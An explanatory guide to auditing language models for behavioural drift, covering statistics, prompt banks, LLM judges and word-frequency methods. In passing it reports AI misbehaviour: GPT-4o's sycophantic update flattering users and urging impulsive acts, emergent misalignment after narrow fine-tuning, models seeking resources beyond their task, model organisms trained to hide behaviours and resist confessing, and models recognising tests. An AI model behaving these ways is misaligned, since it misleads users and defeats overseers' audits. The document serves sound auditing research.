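# Auditing trained language models for unwanted behavioural drift

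## What behavioural drift is and what an audit compares

Behavioural drift is a change between versions of a language model in how it tends to respond to the same prompts. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Developers shape these probabilities through training, which adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers used to compute them. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training for one purpose can also change its answers to unrelated prompts.

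OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company's evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

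A drift audit compares two models. The reference model is the earlier or untouched version, and the audited model is the version being examined. The auditor gives both the same fixed set of prompts, called the prompt bank, and compares their answers.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks whether a small town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones. In this invented case the reference model answers:

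The town should probably not switch to electric buses yet. They cost more to buy, and a small depot may lack the power supply to charge them. But they are quieter and cheaper to run, so the town should reconsider when its present buses wear out.

The audited model answers:

Electric buses are quieter and cheaper to run. They cost more to buy, and a small depot may lack the power supply to charge them. On balance, the town should switch now.

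Both answers contain the same four facts. The most obvious difference is that "crucially" appears twice in the second answer and never in the first. If the audited model does this everywhere, it has a verbal tic, a word or phrase that it uses far more often than the content calls for. Any lexical method, one that looks for particular words, phrases or character patterns, could find it.

The stance, which is the position a text takes on a question or towards the person it addresses, has also changed from waiting to buying. A word count could easily miss this because the vocabulary is nearly the same. The argument structure, which is the order and connection of claims, reasons, concessions and conclusions, has changed as well. The first answer opens with its conclusion and ends with a condition for reconsidering, while the second ends with its conclusion and includes no such condition. A model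 can acquire any of these changes without the other two.

A single pair of answers is no evidence of drift, though. Asked again, the reference model might recommend switching now.

### How training changes more than its target

Developers make a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the scale as billions or trillions of examples and calls the result a base model. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, along with whatever habits and opinions are common in the text. A new mix of pretraining data can therefore shift behaviour across every subject at once.

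The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as teaching a model "to produce answers in the right shape". The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common, such as length or tone. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) examined a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its answers to general prompts averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 before fine-tuning. Such narrow training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

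Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two methods. Developers can train a reward model on ranked answers to predict human preferences, then use its scores to improve the language model. Alternatively, they can adjust the language model's weights directly from the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Raters may like an answer for its warmth or confidence as well as its content, and the training does not separate these reasons.

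Reinforcement learning makes answers that score highly on a reward signal more likely. The signal may come from a reward model, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts a model already makes. A habit too rare to notice in the reference model can therefore become common in the audited one. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward. In the GPT-4o case, the company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so auditing the changes one by one would not have replaced auditing the finished model.

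Not every developer uses all four stages or keeps them in this order. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence. The K2 Team, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six open models, trained separate reinforcement-learning experts for its largest model, merged their weights and fine-tuned the result. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so a side effect can persist into later stages. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a short preference stage to counter this. Both projects released checkpoints from every stage, so an auditor can find the stage at which a behaviour first appeared. This is impossible when a developer publishes only the final model.

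### The definition

For any prompt, a model has a probability of giving each possible answer, written p(answer | prompt). Drift on that prompt is the difference between p_reference(answer | prompt) and p_audited(answer | prompt). An audit reports this difference averaged over its prompt bank:

drift = the average, over every prompt x in the bank, of d( p_reference(· | x), p_audited(· | x) )

The dot stands for all possible answers, and d is the auditor's chosen measure of difference. If the reference model recommends waiting in 70% of its answers to the bus question and the audited model does so in 40%, the drift in stance on that question is 30 percentage points.

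Nobody can list every possible answer, so auditors simplify, and they do it in different ways:

- Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and subtracts the reference model's acceptable rate from the audited model's.
- Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each answer a score between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example, and compare the two distributions of scores. They count a shift only if the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance, ε, which the auditor sets. At ε = 0, any change counts.
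- Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group related prompts, average each model's answer probabilities within a group, and compare the resulting texts.

Each simplification throws something away. A toxicity score will not register that conclusions have moved to the end.

Averages can also hide drift. If a model's support for electric buses rises and its support for trams falls by the same amount, its average support for public transport does not change. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same although two of them clearly shifted. Auditors should report results for each group of prompts as well as in total.

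A definition of drift also has to include the settings the model is tested under. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would decline resources or powers beyond what its task needed. Kaplan then compared it with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. When the model trained on harmful advice could reason before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the rate was 30 points lower. The weights were the same in both tests, so a drift figure is incomplete unless it comes with the reasoning setting.

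The definition does not distinguish intended from unwanted change. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a statement of what the developer meant to achieve, such as the aim of the training run or a published description of proper behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the flattery of April 2025 counts as unwanted even though users in the trial liked it. Without such a statement, the auditor can report a change, such as shorter answers, but someone else must decide whether it is a fault.

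### Changes outside the model

Users usually use a model as part of a system that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), filters, default settings and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these other parts can change behaviour while the model's weights stay the same. When OpenAI repaired GPT-4o, it edited the system prompt first and restored the earlier model afterwards.

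Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding product. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and added a system prompt instruction to keep text short. Users reported that the model had become worse. The API, through which outside programs call the model directly, was unaffected. An auditor testing the product would have found a lot of drift and might have blamed the training, even though the same tests run through the API would have found none.

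Faults in the serving software can also affect API responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that, in the worst hour, 16% of requests for one model went to servers set up for a different purpose. A second fault put occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in a compiler, could exclude the most probable token from selection. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Auditors should therefore record the route, system prompt, settings and date of every request, and repeat a surprising result on another day.

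An outside auditor may be unable to tell whether a provider has changed how it delivers a model or has replaced or removed the model behind a name. API responses don't show which has happened, or whether either has. Facchini (2026) draws this distinction in *Auditing a Moving Target*, which asked models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under the same name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its former size.

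### Three questions and four kinds of access

An audit may ask whether anything has changed, what has changed, or what caused the change. The answers it can give depend on what the auditor can reach:

- **Outputs** are the texts that the model returns.
- **Token probabilities** also show how likely the alternatives were. If the chance of "crucially" at some point in a sentence rises from 2% to 4%, the probabilities show it in one request, while outputs would show it only after many hundreds.
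- **Weights and activations** are the numbers inside the model. Activations are the intermediate values that it computes while processing a prompt.
- **Training data** means the examples and reward signals behind the change.

| Question | Outputs | Token probabilities | Weights and activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Needed, often enough | Useful for small changes | Useful | Not needed |
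| What has changed? | Needed, often enough | Useful | Needed if the change rarely shows in answers | Useful |
| What caused it? | Needed, not enough | Useful | Useful | Needed if the cause lies in training |

If the system prompt or the serving software caused the change in behaviour, none of this will identify the cause, and the auditor will need the operator's deployment records.

Many documents classify access to a model by colour, but they define the colours differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "grey-box" to mean a limited view of the model's internals, including token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the internals. It also counts training data as white-box access,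 whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it "outside-the-box". It is safer to state exactly what the auditor can access than to rely on a colour.

More access does not always help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access, number of queries and computing power across three audit tasks. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in false responses. None of the tasks was drift detection, and two of them used small classifiers, so the result supports little more than matching access to the question. The evidence on hidden causes is more direct. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective,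 and a team with only API access did not.

### Telling drift from chance

Suppose the auditor asks each model the bus question 200 times. "Crucially" appears in 10 of the reference model's answers and 22 of the audited model's. Two batches from one unchanged model would also differ somewhat because each answer is a random draw, and this variation is called sampling noise. Kaplan measured it with a null test, taking two batches of answers from each of 40 model set-ups. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two batches.

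The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were really the same. For 10 against 22 out of 200, a standard test gives about 0.03, which is commonly misread as a 3% probability that the models are the same. By convention, auditors often treat a p-value below 0.05 as a finding, which means accepting a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. In Kaplan's null test, 2 of the 40 comparisons showed an apparent difference at this level, as expected.

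Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. If the true share of answers containing "crucially" rises from 5% to 11%, an audit with 200 answers from each model will detect the rise only about 60% of the time. When an audit finds no drift, its report should include the smallest drift it could have detected. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points, at 80% power, in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. Where answers varied more, the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points.

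The more things an auditor measures, the more false alarms they should expect. If they check 100 words and none has changed, about five will still have p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005 here and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. "Crucially", with a p-value of 0.03, is then no longer significant, unless the auditor had named that word alone before looking at the results. The correction also reduces the test's power.

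A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests, it compares the smallest with 1/100 of the chosen rate, the second with 2/100, and so on, then reports every result up to the last one that passes. At a rate of 5%, the eighth smallest p-value passes if it is no higher than 0.004, eight times the Bonferroni threshold. This approach suits an audit whose findings will be checked further, but Bonferroni is better where even one false accusation would do serious harm. Richter and colleagues warn that testing repeatedly as answers come in also raises the false-alarm rate, unless the test allows for it.

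### Judges, scores and practice models

A short script can count how often a model writes "crucially", but deciding whether an answer recommends waiting requires understanding the answer. For thousands of answers, auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies the outputs of other models. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. It agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, though that check covered only 60 replies and one of the two reviewers was an AI. A judge's errors matter less in a comparison than in a single score, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The comparison will still miss any change that the judge can't detect at all. Pope and colleagues also take the easy precaution of hiding from the judge which model wrote each answer.

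The AUC measures how well a judge's scores separate two sets of answers. It is the chance that a random answer from one set scores higher than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if a judge rating eagerness to buy buses gives three audited answers 90, 60 and 40 and two reference answers 50 and 20, the audited answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Unlike a p-value, the AUC does not improve just because the sample grows. When Pope and colleagues instructed one model to adopt a persona, their descriptions of the difference reached an average AUC of 0.94. For a real edit to a model's stored knowledge, the average on one prompt set was 0.63. A difference that weak can be real even if readers cannot use it to tell which model wrote a particular answer.

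A judge given a fixed question can detect only what the auditor thought to ask about. Model diffing compares two models without specifying in advance which differences to look for. Kempf and colleagues used it on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes in formatting. They then checked with a pattern search, which found tables in 0.7% of one version's answers and 13.9% of the other's.

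To learn whether a method works, auditors need cases with a known answer, such as model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour. Kempf and colleagues used one that assumed its user was a woman. Neither of their diffing methods found the assumption, because the model never expressed it in its answers to their general prompts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent's three best tools needed only the models' outputs. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing removed most of that benefit.

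A high success rate may therefore depend more on how researchers made the organism than on the audit method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that training on a narrow dataset about one quirk can make the quirk unrealistically easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of an organism's realism correlate with audit results, but does not show that one causes the other. Anyone judging an audit method by its score on model organisms should ask how those models learned their behaviour and whether the drift in question could have arisen the same way.

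## Choosing the reference model, the prompts and the sample size

### The reference model

An auditor can usually compare the audited model with the previous release, the checkpoint saved just before a suspect training stage, or a control, which is a copy of the starting model trained the same way on neutral data.

The previous release is the natural reference for finding changes that users will notice, and outsiders can often get access to it. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families of models over three successive versions to see whether newer versions wrote more secure code. They advise developers to compare each version with its predecessor for every type of weakness. But two releases may differ in every stage of training, so this comparison does not identify the cause of a difference. It can also miss slow drift. If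 each of five updates lowers a rate by 2 percentage points and the audit can only detect a fall of 5, every update will pass although the rate has fallen by 10. It is therefore worth keeping one old release as a second, fixed reference for as long as it remains available.

Using the checkpoint from just before a suspect training stage as the reference narrows the cause of any drift to that stage. This works badly when the developer meant the stage to transform the model. A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so comparing it with its fine-tuned successor produces a long list of expected differences. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of further training on any data.

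A control model fine-tuned on harmless data can help show how much of a behavioural change comes from fine-tuning itself. In Kaplan's medical experiment, the unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 6,000 harmful answers, it refused 62%, a drop of 25 points. But a control that Kaplan fine-tuned on correct answers to the same 6,000 questions refused 79%, so about 8 of the 25 points may have come from fine-tuning rather than from the harmful answers. This split is approximate because the test had only 35 questions.

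A control requires an extra training run, access to the training data, and carefully prepared neutral data. Kaplan had no harmless counterpart to a set of risky financial advice, so another model wrote one with a similar length and tone. A control trained on this text may pick up the second model's writing habits, which matters if the audit is about style.

### The prompts

Real conversations are the best source of prompts for estimating how often users will encounter a behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with one OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replayed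 conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. A set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7, which is about chance. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method's predictions of the rates themselves were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

Even a developer's own traffic has gaps. Williams and colleagues left out business and API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Their sample would miss drift that appears only when a model reads an attached spreadsheet.

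Outside auditors rarely have such data. Many use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private traffic. For three of the models, the estimated rates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. WildChat contains little agentic work. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

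In a drift audit, ranking models correctly matters more than measuring their exact rates of misbehaviour. When Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat prompts to rank the five models on each kind of misbehaviour, the average correlation with the ranking in real traffic was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. WildChat is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a weak basis for concluding that a model hasn't changed.

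A general bank also contains few prompts on any one subject. Kempf and colleagues' methods missed the assumption about the user's gender, and they found that only a small part of their WildChat prompts could have revealed it. A targeted bank solves this if the auditor chooses the right subject. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed no differences from the original model when they used Persona, a bank of statements about values and personality. They confirmed about ten when they used BOLD, a bank of openings for the model to complete, often about particular people. The altered model tended to leave blanks and to give people the wrong roles.

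Targeted prompts are also easier for models to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far more signs of recognising a test in conventional evaluations than in replayed conversations. Choosing prompts by their past results can also bias the comparison. If an auditor keeps the prompts on which the reference model did badly, the audited model will tend to look better even if nothing has changed, because some of those bad answers were bad luck. For a similar reason, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two behaviours that had shifted in the preliminary run. For one of those behaviours, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12 with the new questions.

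A sensible default is a general bank plus targeted prompts on whatever the training touched.

### When the users change instead of the model

Some auditors track a product's logs instead of using a fixed prompt bank. The rates they measure can then change because the mix of users changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that "crucially" appears in 2% of a model's answers about cooking and 12% of its answers about school essays. In July, 80% of the questions are about cooking and the rest are about essays, so the word appears in 4% of answers. In September, when students return to school, essays make up 90% of the questions and the rate rises to 11%. Comparing the rates within each subject, or using a fixed prompt bank, would show that the model has not changed.

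To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer replayed conversations from its own deployment and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The model was the same both times, so any systematic difference came from the conversations. They also compared GPT-5.4's replayed answers with its live ones, which exposed differences between the test set-up and the real product. The set-up caused most of the largest prediction errors. For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse web search as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2.

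Replayed conversations contain the old model's earlier replies, which the new model may imitate. For an audit of style, it is safer to use only the opening messages.

### The same settings for both models

Both models need the same system prompt, reasoning setting and decoding settings. Decoding settings control how the software draws each token, and the most important is usually temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computed. Lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the top one. Both models should also run on the same server where possible, because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

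Auditors should use the temperature that users get and reduce the noise by collecting more answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to stop the answers from varying. Suppose the recommendation on electric buses depends on a single token, and the share of answers that recommend waiting falls from 90% to 60% after an update. At temperature 0, both versions recommend waiting every time, and the audit misses a drift of 30 percentage points. A fall from 60% to 40% would look like a fall from 100% to 0%.

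### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten pieces of evidence

Several answers per prompt give a better estimate of how a model responds to that prompt. They say less about the model in general, because they all share whatever is peculiar about the question. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score, a measure of how much it would vary if the auditor repeated the test with new prompts, has two parts:

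variance = (B + W / K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts and K is the number of answers to each. B measures how much the model's true rate differs from prompt to prompt, and W measures how much its answers to the same prompt vary. Raising K shrinks only the part of the variance that comes from W, while raising n shrinks both parts. In Miller's worked example, taking two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

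An auditor who counts every answer as independent will report too small a margin of error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The margin also needs to account for related answers when an audit uses different wordings of the same question.

The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts. A program draws prompts at random from the bank, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers to each, and recalculates the difference between the models. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software for this. The program should keep the two models' answers paired by prompt. A prompt that often produces "crucially" from one model will probably do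 so from the other, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes this shared variation.

An auditor who looks for differences and then confirms them needs new prompts for the confirmation. Kempf and colleagues searched with 1,000 prompts and tested the differences they found on 500 others. Pope and colleagues split their data so that all the answers to a prompt were in the same half. If answers to one prompt were in both halves, a quirk of that prompt could turn up in one and be wrongly confirmed in the other.

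### How many answers to collect

Suppose the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise in "crucially" from 4% of answers to 11%. A short pilot run on the reference model can supply the lower rate, and the higher one should be the smallest rise that would matter. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes in medical research, gives a standard formula for comparing two rates, a and b, whose average is m:

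n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The result, n, is the number of answers needed from each model. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With a = 0.04, b = 0.11 and m = 0.075:

n = [1.96 × 0.3725 + 0.842 × 0.3692]² / 0.0049 ≈ 221

The auditor needs about 220 answers per model to detect a rise in a behaviour from 4% to 11%. If the behaviour is a hundred times rarer and rises from 0.04% to 0.11%, the relative rise is the same, but the auditor needs about 24,000 answers per model. In both cases the auditor can expect 9 or 10 occurrences from the reference model and about 25 from the audited one. Detecting a change in rare behaviour depends on the number of occurrences, and it takes far more answers to collect enough of them.

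The formula assumes independent answers, so it is safest to use 220 different prompts and collect one answer to each from both models. The formula also covers only one test. If "crucially" is one of 100 words tested and the auditor applies the Bonferroni correction, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.48 and the required number of prompts rises to about 530.

Halving the smallest drift an audit can detect takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan estimated that detecting a drift of 5 points in the more variable models would take between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30. A better judge would have helped little, since the judge accounted for at most 16% of the variability.

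### When the behaviour never appears

An audit may find no cases of a behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for studying the harms of medical treatments, warns against concluding from such a result that the true rate is zero, and recommends the rule of three. If n answers contain no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

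Finding no cases in 3,000 answers is therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 cases a day in a service that gives a million answers daily. With the 100,000 conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, the limit falls to 0.003%. The rule again assumes independent answers and only covers cases that the judge would have recognised. If a behaviour needs a rare trigger, the auditor will have to search for the trigger directly.

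### The 2023 ChatGPT study and its critics

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. For GPT-3.5, they also measured how much answers to a set of opinion-poll questions varied between two runs of the same version. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the answers changed between versions.

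To test coding, they took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, asked for code only and submitted the replies unedited. The site accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. For GPT-3.5, the figure fell from 22% to 2%. Some news outlets ran headlines saying ChatGPT was getting stupider. But Zou told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

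Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June versions put formatting marks around their code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running as submitted. The first version of the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a revised version, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. This rise is uncertain with only 50 problems. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and by the formula above, detecting such a rise with 80% power would take about 115 problems.

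The critics found a similar flaw in a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite". The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. But its composites included even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to spot, while the critics had excluded numbers with small factors. Estimates of how much ability the March version had to lose therefore depend on which composites make a fair test.

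The fall from 52% to 10% was real drift, and it would have broken any software that ran the replies directly, but it was a mistake to read it as a fall in programming skill. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed construct validity, whether a test measures what people take it to measure, among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Auditors should write down the property they want to measure before choosing a score, then check what else could move that score. For code, they need to measure both how often a reply runs as delivered and how often its code is correct once a script has removed the formatting. For yes-or-no questions, they should use equal numbers of each correct answer, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores only 50%.

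## Counting words and phrases in model outputs

A lexical audit compares how often an audited model and a reference model use each word or short phrase. It needs only the models' outputs, and it produces a ranked list of the words that the audited model uses more or less often.

### From answers to counts

The auditor first collects answers from both models to the same prompts, under the same settings. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, cut 9,853 medical abstracts in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue each first half. These were the base model and Instruct, which had also gone through later training, including DPO. Each version wrote a little over two million words.

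Next, the auditor removes text the model did not write, such as tool output and passages copied from the prompt. Juzek and Ward also had GPT-4o delete repetitive loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is". Such deletions are risky in a drift audit, because a new tendency to open with "Certainly" may be the change the auditor is looking for. A fixed script that keeps a copy of everything it deletes is safer than a second model, which might reword the remaining text.

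A program then converts the text to lower case and one style of apostrophe. It tags each word with its part of speech and its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "delve" and "delves" count as one word, while "run" the verb and "run" the noun count as two. Taggers make mistakes. Juzek and Ward's results, for example, include a verb "multifacete", presumably from "multifaceted", so counts of the original forms are worth keeping too.

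Finally, the auditor counts single words and phrases of two or three words, and divides each count by the total number of words. Rates per million words allow for differences in length, but they mislead when the length of answers has drifted. After training on risky financial advice, Kempf and colleagues' model gave answers about a seventh as long as before. If the model had opened every answer with "Certainly" both before and after training, the word's rate per million words would have risen about sevenfold, although the habit had not changed. The share of answers containing the word would have stayed at 100%, so auditors should report both figures.

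### Why the largest ratios belong to rare words

The simplest way to compare two rates is to divide one by the other:

frequency ratio = rate in the audited model's outputs / rate in the reference model's outputs

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model studied with human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The phrase "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent (common words were dropped before phrases were counted). These ratios measure overuse compared with people rather than drift, since an earlier Gemma may have used "Elara" just as often. Overuse and drift can coincide, though. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors did.

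Ratios become very large when the denominator is close to zero. In Juzek and Ward's study, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of more than 8,000%. But 0.6 per million is only about one use in the base model's whole output, and a second use would have halved the ratio. Thirteen other words near the top of their ranking have the same base rate. Some, such as "necessitate", may well be habits of style, but others, such as "radar" and "theanine" (a compound found in tea), look like subjects of particular papers. Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to several abstracts about radar, where Instruct had continued the subject and the base model had not.

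If the reference model never uses a word, the ratio is infinite. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) avoids this by adding ½ to every count. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of 100,000 sentence endings written by GPT-4.1-mini and in none of the human endings, which gives a ratio of 843. Adding 0.1 instead would have given about 4,200. GPT-4.1-mini does overuse the word, but the size of the ratio depends on the arbitrary choice of what to add.

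Subtracting the rates has the opposite fault of favouring common words, because their rates vary most by chance. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. When they ranked words by difference in rates, "to" and "the" came top. Ratios favoured obscure words. Republicans' odds of using "April" were 7.4 times the Democrats', compared with 5.4 times for forms of "baby".

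Monroe and colleagues reject two common remedies. A stop list, which removes common words before counting, would have deleted "her", a word that matters in a debate about abortion. A minimum count tends to fill the top of the ranking with words that barely reach the minimum.

### The log-odds ratio

Monroe and colleagues' solution is to divide each word's difference by its uncertainty. Suppose the audited model uses a word a times in A words, and the reference model uses it r times in R words. Their measure is the log-odds ratio, δ:

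δ = log[(a + α) / (A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(r + α) / (R + α₀ − r − α)]

Here α is a small number of imaginary uses of the word, added to both models' counts, and α₀ is the total of these numbers over the whole vocabulary. Together they form what statisticians call a Dirichlet prior. It prevents infinite ratios and pulls the estimates for rare words towards zero. The z-score is δ divided by its approximate standard error:

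z = δ / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(r + α))

A word with few uses has a large standard error and therefore a small z-score, even if its ratio is very large. The table shows three invented cases with a million words from each model. The prior is equivalent to 10,000 words of ordinary English, which adds 500 uses of "the", 0.3 of "crucially" and 0.01 of "theanine".

| Word | Reference model | Audited model | Difference | Ratio | z |
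|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 50,600 | 600 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| crucially | 20 | 55 | 35 | 2.75 | 3.9 |
| theanine | 0 | 5 | 5 | infinite | 0.6 |

Ranking by difference would put "the" first, ranking by ratio would put "theanine" first, and ranking by z-score would put "crucially" first. The z-score is approximate and too conservative for counts as small as those of "theanine", but the result for that word is also not significant in an exact test (p ≈ 0.06).

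Researchers set the prior in different ways. *X-Blocks* (2026), which analyses explanations of how automated vehicles behave, bases it on each word's frequency in the full corpus. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, gave every word the same prior. They compared the advice that changed an AI agent's next action with the advice that did not. The most distinctive word was "without", which a stop list might have removed. They also calculated z separately for two sets of tasks and ranked each word by the lower of its two scores. A drift audit can do the same with different groups of prompts, so that one subject does not push a word like "radar" to the top.

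The formula treats every use of a word as a separate piece of evidence. If 25 of the 55 uses of "crucially" came from one answer stuck in a loop, removing that answer would leave 30 uses against 20, and z would fall to 1.4. Juzek guards against this by counting a word at most once in each text. Resampling whole prompts also works.

### What it means to know the word beforehand

In the example, "crucially" goes from 20 to 55 uses per million words, a rise of 175%. If we ignore the prior, which has little effect here, δ is log(55/20), or 1.01. The standard error is √(1/55 + 1/20), or 0.26, so z is about 3.9. A z-score at least this far from zero would occur by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons.

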